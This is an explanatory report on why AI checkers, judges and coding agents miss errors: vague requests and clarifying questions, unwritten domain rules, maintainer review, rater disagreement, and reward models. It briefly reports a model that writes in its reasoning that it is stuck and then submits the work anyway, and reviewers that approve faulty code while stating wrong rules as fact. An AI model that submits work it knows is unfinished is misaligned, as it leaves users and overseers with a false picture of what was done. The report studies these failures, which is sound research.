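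Li, Wang and colleagues ran two weaker models under three conditions to separate the effect of asking questions from programming skill. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks with no interview, 49% after one, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash went from 5% to 39% to 71%. The interviews closed 62% and 52% of the gap between having no interview and having the complete requirements. The instructions told the agents to clarify important details, so these results are better evidence of what asking can achieve than of whether models would ask unprompted. When the nine models tested had to describe requirements that the client had fully explained, they still got 3–6% of them wrong.

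A client's answers can also help a checker if the system passes them on. If the reviewer works in a fresh session and sees only the original request and the finished code, as in one of the set-ups that Song compared, it still lacks the information that the client gave in the interview.

### What makes a good question

A model that asks clarifying questions may still ask them badly. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made each of 750 short programming problems vague in three ways: by removing its goal, by removing a technical condition, or by replacing a precise term with a loose one such as "clean up". A scripted user then answered the models' questions. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions and needed 1.5 turns on average for each, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and needed 2.4. GPT-5-Coder tended to put all its questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked one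 question at a time and identified what else it needed only after the reply.

The average covers only the conditions a model recovered, so a model can look efficient if it stops early. Aider-GPT5, a coding tool built on GPT-5, averaged 1.6 turns but recovered only 40% of the conditions.

Loose terms were the hardest to handle. When GPT-4o wrote code without asking questions, its success rate fell from 89% on the clear problems to 9% on the vague ones, and to 7% on those with a loose term. A model may notice that a condition is missing, but a loose term such as "clean up" reads like a complete instruction.

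Training can improve a model's choice of questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, by rewarding questions that were specific to the problem, that a user could answer, and that the request had not already answered. They also rewarded questions about the kind of information most closely linked to success, which an earlier experiment had suggested was error messages. They then gave the same coding agent the answers to different models' questions on 250 incomplete problems.

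| Source of questions | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None needed (full description) | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's and GPT-5's results differed by three problems, so CLARITI's main gain was doing as well with 41% fewer questions. Error information was the subject of 26% of its questions, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

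Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate dropped to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. That may be right, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and a smaller version of GPT-5 with the same 34% share reached a success rate of 29.6%, so something else probably changed as well. Even after training, when the share was 37%, the simulated user could not answer most of the questions.

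### Rewriting the request instead

If users find questions tiresome and often cannot answer them, a system could try to resolve the ambiguity itself. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, reasoning that most people who use an ambiguous phrase mean it in the ordinary sense, and that many requests include an example that shows what the user wants. Their tool, SpecFix, rewrites the request so that a model will reliably choose the more likely reading or the one that fits the example.

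SpecFix has a model write 20 programs from the original request, runs them on the same inputs, and groups those that behave alike. Each group represents one reading of the request. If any group reproduces the examples in the request, SpecFix picks the largest such group. If none does, it takes a program from the largest group overall and repairs it until it reproduces the examples. It then prompts the model for a small change to the request that would allow the chosen program and rule out the rest.

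One request in the paper asks for a program that deletes "repeating" connections from a list. This could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and deleting the others. The attached example fits only the first meaning, yet all 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 followed the second. SpecFix added to the request that the program should keep only the connections that appear exactly once, and DeepSeek-V3 then got it right every time. A checker could have caught the original error by running the example, so it needed no outside context.

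The rewritten requests raised the success rate of a single attempt by an average of 4.3% across three models and two sets of short programming problems. On one set, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 82.0% to 87.6%. A rewrite made with one model also helped the others, which suggests that SpecFix clarified the text rather than just exploiting one model's quirks.

Each problem in these benchmarks has one right answer for everybody, but real users can mean different things by the same request. SpecFix cannot determine which meaning a particular user intends, so a rewrite of the film request would still fail the 30% who meant the rarer reading. The published results show a faint sign of this problem. In four of the six combinations of model and problem set, the share of problems for which the model ever produced a correct program fell slightly after the rewrite. Jia and colleagues attribute such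 losses to the more definite wording, which ruled out solutions that had been correct by luck. A user who meant the rarer reading could have got a correct program only through that kind of luck.

Rewriting an ambiguous request can also mislead later checks. A checker that receives only the rewritten film request gets a clear instruction and a query that matches it, with no sign that the original was ambiguous. The designer can avoid this by also passing on the original wording.

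### The limits of asking

The owner of the online shop could not have warned the agent about double charges, however good the question. In TiGanEval, the simulated owner is told to answer "I do not know" in such cases and send the agent back to the project, which is the best reply available. Most other studies of asking use a simulated user who knows all the answers, so they probably overstate how much asking helps with real people. In the real conversations behind *SWE-Clar*'s tasks, for example, clients revealed about 69% of the requirements missing from the first message within the first quarter of the conversation. They revealed the other 31% later, and may not have thought of some of them any sooner, but the simulated client knows them all from the start.

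Questions also take up the user's time. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. As with abstaining, the agent has to weigh the harms. If a wrong guess wastes an hour and a question takes the user two minutes, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than one chance in thirty of being wrong. Few guesses in programming are that safe, so an agent that applied the rule to each decision separately could ask dozens of questions. Some users cannot be reached, and Li, Wang and colleagues had their agents ask everything at the start because clients can seldom keep answering throughout a long project.

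Deciding which questions are worth asking is also hard. According to *CONTRA* (2026), models that decide for themselves often miss necessary questions. The main alternative, sampling several programs and asking whenever they behave differently, produces many unnecessary ones. In an example from Jia and colleagues, that method led GPT-4o to ask five questions about one short request, four of which made no difference to the program. *CONTRA* proposes a way to filter such questions and reports better results than either approach, with coding agents built on models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

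A filter can't help if the model never raises the question. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description, without the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps became apparent only after work had begun, when an agent may already have built on a wrong assumption. Sampling several programs doesn't reliably expose the gaps either. DeepSeek-V3 misread "repeating" the same way in all 20 samples, so they showed no sign of doubt. A model may also notice a gap and continue anyway. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed under alignment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted the work.

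Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding each question that identified a real gap in the requirements and penalizing each that did not. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks. But the reward depended on gaps that human annotators had created and recorded, so the model could not be rewarded for finding a gap the annotators would have overlooked.

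## Missing knowledge of the domain or the organisation

Even a clear and complete request can lead to wrong work, because the output may have to follow a rule that the user never thought to mention. For example, people who write hospital software seldom tell each other that the code for an injury's external cause can't be listed as the main diagnosis, because they assume everyone in the trade knows.

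Whether a checker can know such a rule depends largely on where the rule is recorded. Published conventions appear in standards, manuals and textbooks, so a model may have learned them in training, but it may have missed them or learned them wrongly. A model can't use private written rules and records, such as a company's refund policy or a patient's file, unless somebody supplies them. Unwritten practice exists only in what people do and remember. For example, a team may avoid a software library because it once caused them trouble, and a new member learns this when a colleague objects.

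Work that breaks a rule of the domain or the organisation can look flawless. For example, a function might calculate how many minutes of reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. The international rule is 30 minutes for jets and 45 for aircraft with piston engines. If a programmer swaps the two numbers, the function still runs, handles every input and reads as well as the correct version. A test won't expose the mistake if its author had the same wrong numbers in mind.

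### Code that breaks the rules of a trade

Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, used this swap in one of three small experiments on whether models notice broken conventions. Each experiment used five short Python functions, each with one planted bug. A model reviewed each function five times, with a neutral prompt and no statement of what the function was supposed to do. For comparison, Zietsman ran a test scenario for each bug, which gave an example situation and its expected result.

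The first experiment used five textbook bugs, including an off-by-one error in page numbering and a mistake in the leap-year rule for centuries. Claude found all of them in every run.

The bugs in the second experiment were wrong only by the conventions of a trade. Claude still found three of them every time: an insurance premium that always assumed a 365-day year, a tax calculation that ignored brackets, and an aircraft maintenance schedule that waited for both of two limits when either one should have triggered the work. Zietsman points out that these three left clues in the code. For example, programmers in any field treat a fixed 365 as a warning sign. The fourth bug based a pool of share options on a company's value after an investment instead of before it, and Claude found it in four runs out of five.

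Claude missed the fifth bug in all five runs. The function estimated an interest rate between two known points by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between the values. According to Zietsman, the market convention is log-linear interpolation, which draws the line between their logarithms. Halfway between 2 and 8, the linear method gives 5 and the log-linear method gives 4. Both methods are mathematically valid, so nothing in the code showed that it used the wrong one. In every run, Claude questioned whether the data was sorted but declared the function correct.

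The third experiment used five more conventions and four reviewing tools: Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini, and Amazon Q, which runs on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how many of the five reviews found each bug.

| Convention that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
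| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Injury-cause codes can't be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of weights in a ship number's check digit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A rule of electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Three of the four tools missed the fuel swap every time. One of them, Claude, gave the swapped values as the official rule in all five of its reviews and approved the code on that basis. A developer who read one of these reviews would have become more confident that the faulty code was correct. Zietsman suggests that the wrong values seem plausible because a larger aircraft might be expected to need a larger reserve.

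Gemini found the swap in every run, so a model can learn the fuel rule. More training on aviation rules could teach the other three tools to find it. No tool found the diagnosis bug, and Zietsman concludes that the relevant rule was missing from the training data of all four. The experiment can't establish this, because the rule is in published coding guidelines and a model may have learned a rule but fail to apply it when reviewing a function. Asking each model directly what the guidelines require would help distinguish the two explanations.

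Two accidents during the experiments let the models compare two texts instead of relying on knowledge of the domain. In the first run of the second experiment, each function's docstring, a short description at the top of the code, stated the convention. Claude was comparing the code with the docstring, so Zietsman replaced the docstrings with neutral ones and started again. In the third experiment, Gemini had read the specification files on the computer before it answered, so Zietsman reran it without access to them.

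Small clues in the code also affected whether Amazon Q found the bug. The gas function originally contained an unused import, a line that loads a tool for handling lengths of time. Amazon Q found the bug in all five runs with that line present and in two runs after Zietsman removed it.

These experiments show that such blind spots exist, but not how common they are. Each used only five bugs, chosen to test Zietsman's hypothesis rather than drawn from real mistakes, and repeated runs of one model on one function aren't independent evidence. The test scenarios caught every bug, but unlike ordinary tests, they targeted bugs whose location was already known. Two of the four reviewers were built on Anthropic models, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Zietsman adds that no public experiment can test the most serious case, code that is wrong only under an unpublished internal policy.

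Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) comes closer to that case. The benchmark has ten tasks from private codebases that the company licensed from real businesses, on matters such as billing and tax, where each business has its own rules. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, resolving 38.8%. But the agents could read the code, and the tasks are hard in other ways, so the score doesn't show how often an unknown rule caused a failure.

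### Would the project accept the change?

Open-source software offers more evidence, because each project's maintainers decide which changes to accept. They know the project's rules and habits, including the unwritten ones. If they reject many changes that passed the tests, missing knowledge of the project is one possible reason.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) found an early sign of this gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on 18 software tasks. The model's changes passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (± 19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found none that could be merged without further work.

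For the larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scored the models relative to that figure. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

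Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across the five models, the share of tasks solved was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when measured by the tests. The adjustment is rough because it relies on only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks and saw only one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again.

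Not all these refusals were due to missing context. The maintainers sorted them into changes that didn't solve the problem, changes that broke other code, and changes of poor quality. When a change doesn't solve the problem, a stronger reviewer could often tell from the request and the code. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that many of the refusals were of this kind. The "poor quality" category mixes needlessly long code, which any competent reader can spot, with code that ignores the project's standards.

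Differences between models suggest that much of the quality problem could be fixed without outside context. METR found that the advance from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, and that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. All of them worked on the same projects from the same descriptions. If a better model can meet more of a maintainer's standards without new information, either the information it needed was already available or the standards were general good practice. METR also expects that better prompting could fix many of these faults.

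Reviewers sometimes reject a change for reasons that have little to do with the code. Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about changes written by AI. They wanted a limited scope, reasons grounded in the project, evidence beyond automated tests, and someone to take responsibility for the code after it was merged, but they didn't reject such changes on principle. Even a correct change may be bad for the project if nobody will maintain it.

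### FrontierCode and the maintainers' own criteria

For a newer benchmark, FrontierCode, maintainers write their standards down. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built it with more than 20 open-source developers, who each spent over 40 hours per task. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of criteria. Blockers are those a maintainer would treat as reasons to refuse the change, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. The other criteria only affect the score. Tests and automatic limits on the size of the change check some of the criteria, and a language model judges the rest against the maintainer's written instructions.

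The prompts include the project's written guidelines on testing and style, so a model that fails didn't lack those, but it may have lacked other knowledge about the project. For example, one task asks for a new function, LOG_WARNING, through which a program should send all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but the lines could end up in different places if somebody later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its output. The maintainer had made it a blocker that the whole message go through the function.

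A careful reviewer could spot that weakness from the code alone, but neither the code nor the task's guidelines show how much the maintainer minds it. Another maintainer might merge the change and mention the weakness in passing. The error therefore combines a plain defect with a missing fact about the project, and benchmark scores can't separate the two.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers requirements an agent should be able to infer from the instructions and the code. For instance, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The second bug is in the files, so failing to fix it isn't a case of missing context.

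Claude Opus 5.5 led at the launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 49.1% in the company's own comparison. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% in that comparison, but it ran at a medium effort setting and Fable at a very high one. The scores are averages across the criteria, with blocked changes counted as zero, so 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of Fable's changes.

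The best models still lose about half the available points on FrontierCode, but the results don't show how much of that loss came from things the model could have worked out and how much from things it could not have known. FrontierCode does provide good evidence that an automated grader can apply a maintainer's private standards once the maintainer has written them out. Writing them out took considerable work. At 40 hours each, the 150 tasks in the first version took at least 6,000 hours, although much of that went into building and testing the tasks.

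### Supplying the rules and records

When the missing fact is recorded somewhere, the obvious remedy is to give it to the checker. The designer can let the checker search the organisation's documents (retrieval), give it access to the whole code repository, or write a file of house rules to include with every request. Trębacz and colleagues, for example, saw an improvement when they gave GPT-5 a whole repository.

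Private records matter most in work about a particular person or object. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that helps assessors write reports on damaged medical devices. These reports can have legal and financial consequences. A language model drafts each section, and a checker compares the draft with the source data for the case. The checker matches dates, numbers and identifiers by exact rules, allowing for different date formats, and compares free text by similarity of meaning. Without the case data, a checker would have no basis for flagging a made-up serial number, because it looks like any other serial number.

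The checker detected over 83% of the false structured details and 72% of the invented statements. It had the case data, so catching the errors it missed didn't require outside context. Errors in the case data itself do require it. If the assessor copied the wrong serial number into the case data, a draft that repeats it will pass.

The system also checks the record for missing facts before the model writes anything. To describe the damage, it requires the device's category and either its type and serial number, or a description of the damage and the party concerned. If the record does not meet this requirement, the system does not generate the text. This catches missing context automatically, but only because somebody who knew the work had listed which facts a report needs.

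Retrieval can also find the wrong document. Sigloch and Benzmüller give the example of a sentence from a technical data sheet, which may be true but is no basis for a report's legal assessment. Their system narrows the search to the right type of section before it ranks the results by meaning. A checker without this filter might find support for a claim in a source that is not an authority on the subject.

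A checker may still misapply a rule it has been given. Jin and Chen (2025 and 2026), cited by Zietsman, found that models given requirements in prose often judged that correct code violated them, and did so more often when the prompt asked for more elaborate reasoning. House rules can therefore add false rejects while removing false accepts. In a live industrial trial by Wang and colleagues (2025), also cited by Zietsman, developers adopted a reviewer's suggestions 90.9% more often when the reviewer worked from specifications written by people. This is encouraging, but adoption measures how useful developers found the suggestions, not how many errors the reviewer caught.

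Liu and colleagues found in their audit of failed attempts that generators ignore written rules as well. If a rule is precise enough, a team can turn it into an automatic check instead of relying on a model to follow it. Zietsman mentions tools that enforce rules about which parts of a program may depend on which others, and these tools give the same result every time.

### Unwritten and outdated rules

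None of these remedies supplies a rule that nobody has recorded. A checker with access to the repository can sometimes infer an unwritten rule from existing code. If every module handles errors in the same way, for example, it can reasonably infer that a new one should too. But the code may be inconsistent. Zietsman gives the example of a project halfway through a move to a new design, with some modules following the new pattern and others the old. A checker can see both patterns, and file dates may show which is newer, but they don't show whether the team still plans to finish the move.

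An outdated rule can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose a shop's handbook allows refunds for 30 days, but the manager has since cut this to 14 without updating the handbook. A checker without the handbook might report that it can't verify a reply promising a refund on day 20. A checker with the handbook will approve that reply, citing the page, and reject a correct reply that refuses the refund, because nothing in the handbook shows that the rule has changed.

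Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs break a rule of the organisation and the rest are correct. Of the 100, 60 break a current written rule, 30 break an unwritten rule that has left no trace in any record, and 10 follow an outdated handbook entry. A checker that applies the handbook perfectly rejects the 60 and passes the other 40, so the error rate falls from 10% to 40 in 940, or 4.3%, among the outputs it passes. The rate would be slightly higher if the checker also rejected some correct outputs that followed the updated rule. An hour spent correcting the handbook might remove 10 of the 40 remaining errors.

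People who know the unwritten rules could record them as cases come up. When a maintainer refuses a change and explains why, for example, the explanation can go into the house rules for the next checker to use. But maintainers often don't explain. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined changes that open-source maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI work. Most of the flags and refusals came with no reason, and the reasons given ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". Neither of those reasons would give a later checker a useful house rule.

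## Personal preferences and legitimate disagreement

A maintainer who refuses a change because it "looks AI" may be expressing a taste, and no handbook could show whether the taste is correct. In an example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and another explains in 53 words that it depends on the person. Raters disagreed about which response was better.

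If a response is for one user, that user's preference for long or short answers is missing context that a system can ask about or infer from past choices. But if the same response has to serve everyone who asks, some people will dislike it whether it is long or short, and there may be no further fact that makes one verdict right. Only this second kind of disagreement could be what Majumdar calls unresolvable context. The two cases are easy to confuse because both appear in the data as disagreement between raters.

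### Judges that know the user

Some automated judges receive information about the person they are judging for. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model condensed each listener's history into a short profile, and a judge used the profile to decide whether recommended episodes would suit that listener. This judge did about as well as one with the full history. Both missed 34% of the episodes that clashed strongly with the listener's taste.

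*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) imitates a single evaluator. It gives a model the evaluator's earlier judgments, the reasons for them, and a record of how the evaluator used the rating screen. The model first predicts whether the evaluator would prefer one of two new responses or have no preference, and then predicts which one they would prefer.

Past choices can mislead, because people want different things on different occasions. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) therefore separates a user's profile, which stays the same across requests, from the preference behind one particular request. *EpiPersona* (2026) similarly separates stable traits, such as values or profession, from passing ones, such as the tone someone wants today. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) examines assistants that apply stored preferences where they don't belong. In one case, the memory records that the user likes a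 lively home and often hosts small reunions, and the user asks about Valentine's Day gifts for a moody cat. A judge with the same memory might mark down a good answer for leaving out the reunions. A profile helps in guessing what the user wants, as the search history did for the film request, but asking the user is more reliable.

### Why raters disagree, and whether judges notice

Zhang and colleagues studied two collections of human ratings, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people compared or scored the same pairs of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The table shows how often each main cause contributed, excluding disputes about when and how a model should refuse a request. One disagreement can have several causes.

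| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

These causes need different remedies. A clarifying question can settle an ambiguous request, and a better checker could catch many of the errors that some raters missed. Disagreements about length, format and taste mostly reflect real differences between people. The percentages are approximate, because the researchers who sorted the disagreements agreed only moderately with one another about the causes.

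Zhang and colleagues then tested whether an automated judge would call a tie, as it ideally should, when people disagreed about which response was better. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided people and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner slightly less often when people disagreed (57%) than when they agreed (65%).

Such verdicts can penalise reasonable behaviour. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a model as its judge. In 21 of them, people could reasonably disagree about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the response that complied in all 21. In six others, one model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and its response lost the comparison in five. Six cases are very few, but a developer who tuned a model to such a judge could train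 it not to ask for clarification.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Even when people disagree this often, an automated judge can agree with them more than they agree with each other. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) took as its main hypothesis that agreement between raters is roughly an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* to show that this does not hold in general.

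Suppose each rater prefers response A to response B with probability 0.7. Two raters make the same choice 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time. It matches the majority of three raters 78% of the time, the majority of five 84%, and the majority of 101 more than 99.99%.

The judge beats the 58% agreement between raters without any information about individual raters, because it always picks the more popular answer. For any split in which a share *p* of raters, at least half, prefers A, two raters agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is never more than *p*, the probability that the judge agrees with a rater. The best possible judge therefore agrees with a rater at least as often as two raters agree with each other.

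Agreement with a random rater does have a cap when the judge knows nothing about that rater. It can't exceed the share of raters who give the most common verdict, here 70%, for the same reason that a checker of the film request must be wrong for 30% of users. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, uses this limit and points out that a ceiling has no meaning until the target is specified. The target could be a random rater's label, the majority's label or the whole distribution of labels.

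The disagreement in the example doesn't limit how often a judge can match the majority of a large group, or one rater whose habits it has learned. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes a case of the latter in recordings of brain activity. Experts usually agree on 82–88% of such recordings, but this didn't limit models on a data set that a single team had labelled, because the models could learn that team's way of judging.

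The probability of 0.7 could mean that 70% of raters always prefer A, or that every rater picks A seven times in ten. The figures above are the same in both cases, but a judge that knew each rater's taste could agree with all of them in the first case and only 70% of the time in the second. Asking the same people twice distinguishes the two, because raters with fixed tastes would always repeat their verdict, while the others would repeat it only 58% of the time. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends this check and finds that studies of language processing very rarely report it. The Twitter study did report it, and in all but one of its data sets people agreed with themselves more than with each other, so part of the disagreement was between people.

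### Measured agreement on expert work

GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents, sales forecasts and engineering designs. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5 and compared its verdicts with the experts' on 208 tasks. They counted half an agreement when only one of the two verdicts was a tie. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and the grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time.

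The best possible grader might agree with a random expert more than 70.8% of the time, depending on how the experts' disagreements were spread across tasks. If the experts were unanimous on some tasks and evenly split on the rest, it would agree 71% of the time. If they split about 82 to 18 on every task, it would agree 82% of the time. The actual grader was therefore between 5 and 17 points below its ceiling, and some of its weaknesses were unrelated to taste. It lacked internet access and some fonts, and it agreed less with experts about work by capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output.

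Individual experts' verdicts were also unreliable. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the new ratings favored GPT-5's work.

Three 2026 studies cover other kinds of judgment. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* compared scores for answers to business cases. *EUDAIMONIA* asked people and a judge whether a chatbot's response showed one specified fault. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, five models and three people rated the quality of answers to questions about culture.

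| Study | Measure | Human with human | Judge with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Same preference, with half credit for ties | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten points | 46.7% | 40% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Same yes-or-no answer | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* | Correlation of scores | 0.474 | 0.418 |

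The judges came fairly close to human agreement in all four, although the business figures come from only ten grading assignments. Agreement was highest for everyone on the narrow yes-or-no question. The cultural study also had the same people and models apply two more subjective standards. Everyone's agreement was lower on these, but the judges' fell further, to 58% and 66% of the human level.

Some comparisons make the judge look better than it is. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that its judges' agreement with five experts was within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. But it compared the judges with the experts' combined label, which is easier to match than one person's. In the 0.7 example, a judge that always chooses A matches the majority of three raters 78% of the time, while two individual raters agree 58% of the time, so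 comparing those figures would be misleading. The study also compared the judges with each expert separately, which is fairer, and still found substantial agreement.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with nine students who had rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement with one another was 0.23 and the model's agreement with their median rating was 0.28, so the model seemed to do better than people. When He and colleagues instead compared each student with the median of the other eight, the students scored 0.40. The difference between 0.28 and 0.40 could be chance in such a small set, but across the paper's other two benchmarks, on summaries of code and descriptions of changes, people did significantly better than the model overall.

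A similar illusion arises when researchers look only at the items that divided people most. Because these items were selected for disagreement, the raters hardly agree on them, and anybody who wasn't among those raters looks good by comparison. In a study by He and colleagues, a human rater put in the judge's place had an even larger apparent lead than GPT-4-turbo. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges.

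### Several defensible answers

Even a single careful rater may find more than one verdict reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) consider a rater who must say whether a comment is toxic and finds both "yes" and "no" defensible. A form that allows only one answer forces a choice. If people tend to choose "yes" and an LLM judge tends to choose "no", the two will seem to disagree even though both would have given both answers if the form had allowed it.

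Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the one chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by theirs. The usual method forces raters to pick a single answer, and it had favored models that resolved doubtful cases the same way the raters did.

In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in conversations, annotators reviewed the cases in which they had disagreed with an automated judge. This time they could see the judge's label and reasons, and they often found the label acceptable. More than one label may have been defensible in these cases, or the judge's reasons may have persuaded the annotators, and the study warns against treating the result as independent agreement.

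### What happens when training pools people's ratings

Disagreement also affects how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, developers first train a *reward model* to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then train the generator to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a checker that learned its standards from many people's ratings.

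*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term *hidden context* for anything that affects these ratings but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poorer families. If these users make up 80% of the total, and including the information makes an answer one point less useful to each of them but ten points more useful to each of the other 20%, then including it helps by an average of 1.2 points per user. But the answer without it wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher. A comparison records which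 response someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them. The researchers prove that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They also prove that, given enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks each response by how often it would beat the alternatives on average. This matches a voting rule called the Borda count, which can rank a response first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so B averages 70% and comes first, although most raters prefer A. Without C in the comparisons, A would win. Raters who know this have a reason to lie, because if the 60% pretended to like C better than B, B's average would fall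 to 40% and A would come first.

Pooling does not cause this harm if hidden context acts like similar random noise on every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model then ranks responses by their average usefulness.

One remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. A wide range is a sign that hidden context matters. Researchers tested the model on ratings from people who had followed two different instructions, some choosing the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The ratings did not show which instruction each person had followed. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, an ordinary reward model ranked the harmful response higher 25% of the time. For a version of the new model that ranked responses by the low end of their range, the figure was 13%. This version's accuracy on ordinary questions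 of helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

Later results on disagreements between ordinary raters were weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify the pairs of responses on which people disagreed, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored 0.40–0.49. A version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method scored 0.55 and 0.57 on the two collections, but became much worse at predicting which response people preferred. Zhang and colleagues' own variants scored between 0.58 and 0.65 and predicted preferences about as well as before. They trained these variants on a small model, so a larger one might do better, but so far reward models give only a weak indication of where people will disagree.

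### Noise to remove or information to keep

Researchers disagree about what to do with split ratings. The traditional approach treats them as noise and takes the average or the majority. This works well if raters are trying to measure the same thing and make independent errors. In Zhang and colleagues' data, errors appear to play a part in 14–24% of disagreements. Two statistical tests are meant for people who want to replace human raters with a model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) approves the replacement if the model represents the group better than at least half of the individual raters do, after allowing for the model's lower cost. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a panel of people and a model agrees about as well as a panel of people alone.

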